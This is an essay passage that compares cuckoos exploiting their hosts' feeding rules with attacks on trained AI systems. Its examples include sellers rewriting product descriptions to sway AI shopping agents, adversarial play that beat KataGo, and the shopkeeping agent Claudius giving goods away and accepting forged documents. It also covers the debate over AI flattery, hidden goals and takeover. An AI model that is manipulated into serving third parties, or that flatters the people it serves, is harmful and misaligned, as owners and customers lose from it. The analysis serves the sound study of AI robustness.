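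The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results were very uneven. The rewrite made no clear difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and product type. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points, and the largest was for a phone cover with Gemini. If rewriting had no effect, about one combination in 20 would still show a clear change by chance, so chance does not easily explain six out of 24.

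A higher share does not prove that the seller exploited a weakness, because the new description may have helped the buyer choose by adding something useful that the original left out. It would be exploitation if wording that added no relevant information raised sales, or if customers ended up with products that suited them less well, but the experiment measured neither.

The rewrite may also have worked because a language model wrote it. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested whether language models' choices depend on whether a person or another model wrote the text. The models chose between product descriptions and between accounts of scientific papers, and mostly favoured text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over text by people. A model might prefer machine-written text simply because it is better written, so the researchers also asked people to choose.

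If buying models have such a preference, a seller might gain from any machine rewrite, even one made without sales figures or knowledge of the buyer. Allouah and colleagues compared the new descriptions only with the originals, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from studying the buyer's choices. A second rewrite by a model that had not seen the sales figures would help separate the two effects.

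The preferences that sellers might exploit can change without warning. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones, so the figures from 2025 are a poor guide to which positions or phrases work now. A seller would have to search again after each update, but in these experiments the search took only a few hundred simulated purchases and one request to another model.

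## Where the comparison between hosts and AI systems holds and fails

KataGo and the shopping programs failed in much the same way as a reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo. Each followed a rule that worked under ordinary conditions, then met a case that fitted the rule but defeated its purpose. This pattern can be written as an argument, where "third party" means anyone whose interests the system is not meant to serve.

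1. Training or natural selection rewards a system for responding to cues under the conditions present at the time.
2. Many different response rules would earn the same reward under those conditions.
3. A third party can create options that those conditions did not include.
4. The third party keeps the options that serve its own aim and drops the rest.
5. Good behaviour under the original conditions therefore does not show what the system will choose later.

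Where no cuckoos live, selection cannot favour a warbler that feeds only its own young over one that feeds any chick that gapes in its nest.

A system that is nearly always right about options that arise at random can still be exploited by someone who deliberately searches for its errors. Suppose a shopping program chooses badly in response to one product description in 10,000. A seller who writes a single description will almost never benefit, but one who tests 10,000 has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it every time. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a function that judges whether an AI system's actions look good may be right about nearly all natural inputs and still not be a safe guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones.

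The argument does not show that the system will choose badly. Good behaviour under varied conditions is still evidence, because it excludes some response rules that a narrower test would leave open.

### Evolution as evidence about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to support the first two premises. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, they explain why people like junk food. Natural selection could more easily make sweetness pleasant than build in a concept of nutrition, and for our ancestors sweetness was a good proxy for it. People have since invented unhealthy foods that taste better than anything their ancestors ate.

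A footnote about beavers gives a closer parallel to the cuckoo's trick. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore visible leaks that people have engineered to be silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction improves its score. They argue that it tends to produce whichever mechanism most easily improves the model's behaviour. The training data are also ambiguous, because people's ratings of a model's answers can fit both "do what helps the person" and "do what makes the person say it helped". Yudkowsky and Soares think that current models have acquired something like an impulse to flatter.

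In this account the new options come mostly from greater intelligence and better technology, not from a parasite. But the food example can include a third party, such as a company that tries many recipes and keeps those that sell. That company is searching for weaknesses in people's tastes, whether or not its staff see it that way.

One clear biological case is enough to show that selecting for one thing can produce a response to another, but not how often AI training does this or how large the resulting errors are.

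### Objections to the use of evolution

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which AI systems suddenly become much more capable and methods for controlling them stop working. Pope points out that natural selection affects a person's desires only indirectly, by changing the genes that build a brain, which then learns for itself. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In his view, this arrangement predictably produces people who want things other than spreading their genes, and no sensible developer would copy it, so evolution's failures teach us little about AI.

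Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system meeting new conditions, because each person learns from birth in the modern world. People today and their distant ancestors are therefore more like two systems trained on different data than one system trained in one place and used in another.

Another objection, from a reader's summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is that developers can penalise an AI system for unwanted behaviour, whereas natural selection could not discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* similarly compares developers to breeders, who choose the conditions and the traits they want. This is a real advantage, but it covers only behaviour that developers have thought to look for. KataGo's developers, for example, began training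 it against the ring attack after other researchers had discovered the attack.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* questions whether evolution failed, since human intelligence has enormously increased the number of human descendants. One could defend the reed warbler's feeding rule in the same way, because it works in the great majority of nests, which contain no cuckoo. A rule can succeed on average and still be exploitable. Whether average success is good enough depends on how much damage a single failure can do.

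Yudkowsky and Soares also stress how much natural selection and gradient descent differ. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that natural selection was limited to a genome of about 750 megabytes, and that a few genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights directly and can store far more patterns, so it has less need of such shortcuts. Pope agrees that training is unlike evolution, but he concludes that evolution's failures are no reason to expect the same from AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training is unlikely to reproduce the human values they care about.

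Pope's point about separate training runs is weaker against the cuckoo case than against ice cream. Reed warblers brought more food to a single blackbird chick when researchers played a brood's calls beside it. The warblers were applying an existing rule to a combination of cues they had probably never met. KataGo is an even clearer case because its weights stayed fixed throughout the attack. Misimprinting, in which a host learns a cuckoo's egg as its own, fits Pope's description better. The host has learned from bad data, and the AI equivalent would be tampering with the training examples.

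*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers now have much more direct evidence of how AI systems behave outside their training conditions, and should prefer it to evidence from evolution. That is right for the claim that outsiders can exploit a learned cue, which the experiments with KataGo and the shopping programs establish on their own. Hosts and parasites also provide a record of what happens when both sides keep adapting for thousands of generations, but that record is useful only where the same mechanisms operate in AI.

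### What corresponds to what

*Cuckoo Search via Levy Flights* (2010) describes an optimisation method, a way of searching for good solutions to a problem, inspired by the breeding habits of cuckoos. But no published work seems to compare brood parasitism with the exploitation of trained AI systems, so the comparison here is an inference from separate research on birds and programs.

| At the nest | In AI |
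|---|---|
| Host | AI system |
| Parasite | User, seller or other AI with a different aim |
| The host's own surviving young | The interests of the owner or customer |
| Egg colour, begging calls | Wording, position on a page, arrangement of stones |
| Selection and learning in hosts | Training and later repairs |
| Selection among parasites | The attacker's search |

The comparison is poor on who bears the loss. A warbler that raises a cuckoo leaves fewer offspring, so selection acts against its feeding rule without anyone noticing the mistake. When Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping program, gave goods away, Anthropic lost the money. Such a failure changes the model only if a developer learns of it and decides to retrain.

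### Searching and practising

AI attackers can search much faster than parasites evolve. If one variant in 10,000 works, blind search needs 10,000 trials on average. If each female cuckoo lays eight eggs a year, 1,250 females would need a year to make that many trials. A program that makes ten trials a second would need about 17 minutes. Neither has to search entirely blindly, since cuckoos inherit egg traits that have already worked and the programs that beat KataGo learned from their own games.

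Speed also helps the defender. In the nine-round contest between KataGo and its opponents, finding new attacks took far more computation than learning to resist them. The damage therefore depends more on how much the attacker can gain before the defender responds than on how fast the attacker searches.

A cuckoo cannot practise, because each failure loses an egg and may make the host more alert. Grey bushchats that had just thrown out one foreign egg, for example, became more likely to reject the next. The opponents of the Go program KataGo, by contrast, practised against a fixed copy that learned nothing from their attempts. A seller can practise in the same way against any shopping model that is open to the public.

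An attacker without a copy of the system has to use the real one, whose operator can record the attempts and block the attacker. This is closer to the cuckoo's position. Practice on a similar system may still help, though, since an opponent trained against KataGo won a few games against other Go programs.

### Repairing every copy at once

A developer can repair a model once and replace every copy it controls, while genes for a defence spread through a host population far more slowly. In the earlier toy calculation, a defence against a parasite found in 6 per cent of nests took about 300 years to spread to half the population. KataGo's developers made their program resistant to the original ring attack in about five months.

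The contrast is smaller if one considers hosts' behaviour as well as their genes. Reed warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo, and they learn to mob cuckoos by watching their neighbours. Central repair also does not reach copies that people have downloaded and keep using, and it may stop only the form of attack that the developer has seen. An update can create a new weakness in every copy at once. For example, Google's update to its Gemini shopping model reversed its preference between the two rows of products.

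An attack that works on one copy of an AI model is likely to work on many others because the copies share the same weights, although chance and different instructions may change their answers. Drongos are less exposed to this problem because each female lays eggs of her own type, so a forged egg that succeeds in one nest usually fails in the next.

A developer could imitate egg signatures by training several versions of a model that respond to different cues. If it used ten versions equally often, an attack that worked on only one would succeed a tenth of the time. The versions would have to differ in more than their random starting weights, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. The protection would also be weak if failed attempts carried no penalty, because an attacker could try all ten versions, like a cuckoo that could inspect every clutch before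 laying.

An owner's messages can carry a more direct equivalent of a signature, a code that outsiders cannot produce and that the system checks for. The journalists' forged board documents would then have failed, however convincing they looked. A code would not stop an honest customer from wearing down a shopkeeper, or a seller from buying a better position on a page.

### The price of refusing honest requests

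A helpful AI system that refuses everything suspicious will turn away honest users, just as a host that rejects suspicious eggs may throw out its own. The rule derived for hosts also applies to the AI system. When it cannot tell honest requests from exploitative ones, refusing is better only if the exploitative share is above c ÷ (b + c), where c is the loss from refusing an honest request and b is the loss avoided by refusing an exploitative one.

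Suppose that refusing an honest customer loses a shop $2 and granting an exploitative request loses it $20. The shop should refuse only if more than 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 per cent, of such requests are exploitative. If granting an exploitative request could lose $1 million, the threshold falls to about two in a million. A system that rightly grants most requests for discounts may therefore be wrong to grant access to a bank account as readily.

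An AI system's position differs from a warbler's in two ways. It can often ask for proof before deciding, which may do much less harm than refusing. But the share of exploitative requests can also rise much faster. Cuckoos become more common over years if hosts accept their eggs, while a program that gives things away can attract a crowd within hours. A threshold based on last month's customers may then be far too lenient.

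### Attacks in training

Hosts are poorly defended partly because few of their ancestors met a parasite, which is called the rare-enemy effect. Ordinary AI training can leave a similar gap. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope says that models do not face adversaries during training to the extent that computer security systems do, although they may face hostile users afterwards. He uses this to argue that AI safety need not copy the methods of computer security. But it is a reason for concern about a system that will deal with hostile users, because attackers can exploit this difference between training and use.

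Developers can close some of this gap by making attacks as common in training as they like, whereas hosts cannot choose how often they meet cuckoos. But a commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that such training requires a model of which attacks are possible. KataGo still lost to new attacks after nine rounds of such training, even though the legal moves in Go are known. Everything a customer might say to a shopkeeper is much harder to list than those moves.

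### A successful forgery is not a preference

If a host cannot tell a cuckoo's egg from its own, keeping the egg shows only a limit of its perception, not a preference. The same is true of an AI system that accepts a fake document it cannot distinguish from a real one. To show a preference, the host or system must be able to detect the difference and still choose the substitute. The herring gulls that chose a model egg over their own come closer to this, since both eggs were in front of them and the difference affected their choice.

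A preference between two options is weaker than a goal, because a system with a goal will use different means to reach the same result when circumstances change. A warbler whose goal was to hear rapid begging calls might leave its brood to sit beside a loudspeaker, but nothing in the feeding experiments suggests that warblers do this. There is also no sign that KataGo's goal was to lose its ring of stones. It stayed confident until just before the capture, as one would expect if it was still playing to win and had misjudged the position.

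Claudius's behavior is harder to interpret. After Anthropic gave it a chief executive, it granted fewer discounts but more refunds and store credits. It may have had the goal of pleasing customers and found another way when discounts were blocked. Or it may just have had a habit of granting requests, and customers who could no longer get discounts asked for refunds instead. A better test would block discounts, stop customers from asking for anything else, and check whether Claudius looked for new ways to please them.

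Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that how a mind was formed tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. The argument from third-party options is only about what a system will choose. To conclude anything about what it wants, we would need evidence that it pursues the cue in many situations, including some where no one presents it.

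### When exploitation becomes catastrophic

Exploitation usually does limited damage. Claudius lost a little over $1,000 in the newsroom, and reed warblers have survived alongside cuckoos for a very long time. A cuckoo cannot prosper for long if it destroys the hosts it depends on, but a person who attacks an AI system may have no such reason for restraint.

The result is catastrophic only if the system controls something whose loss would be disastrous and the harm happens before anyone can stop or reverse it. Identical copies of a system make catastrophe more likely, because one attack could cause many failures at once. A program that ran dangerous machinery could do enormous harm by carrying out one forged instruction, even if it had no goal of its own and its only fault was poor checking.

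Yudkowsky and Soares predict a catastrophe in which a superhuman AI pursues a goal its makers never intended and finds the new options itself, without a third party. Their prediction holds only if training produces lasting goals, developers fail to find or correct the wrong ones in time, and the AI can overpower people who try to stop it. Cuckoos and their hosts provide no evidence that any of this will happen. Rejecting the evolutionary argument does not reduce the danger to zero, however. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope put his estimate of doom at around 5 per cent.
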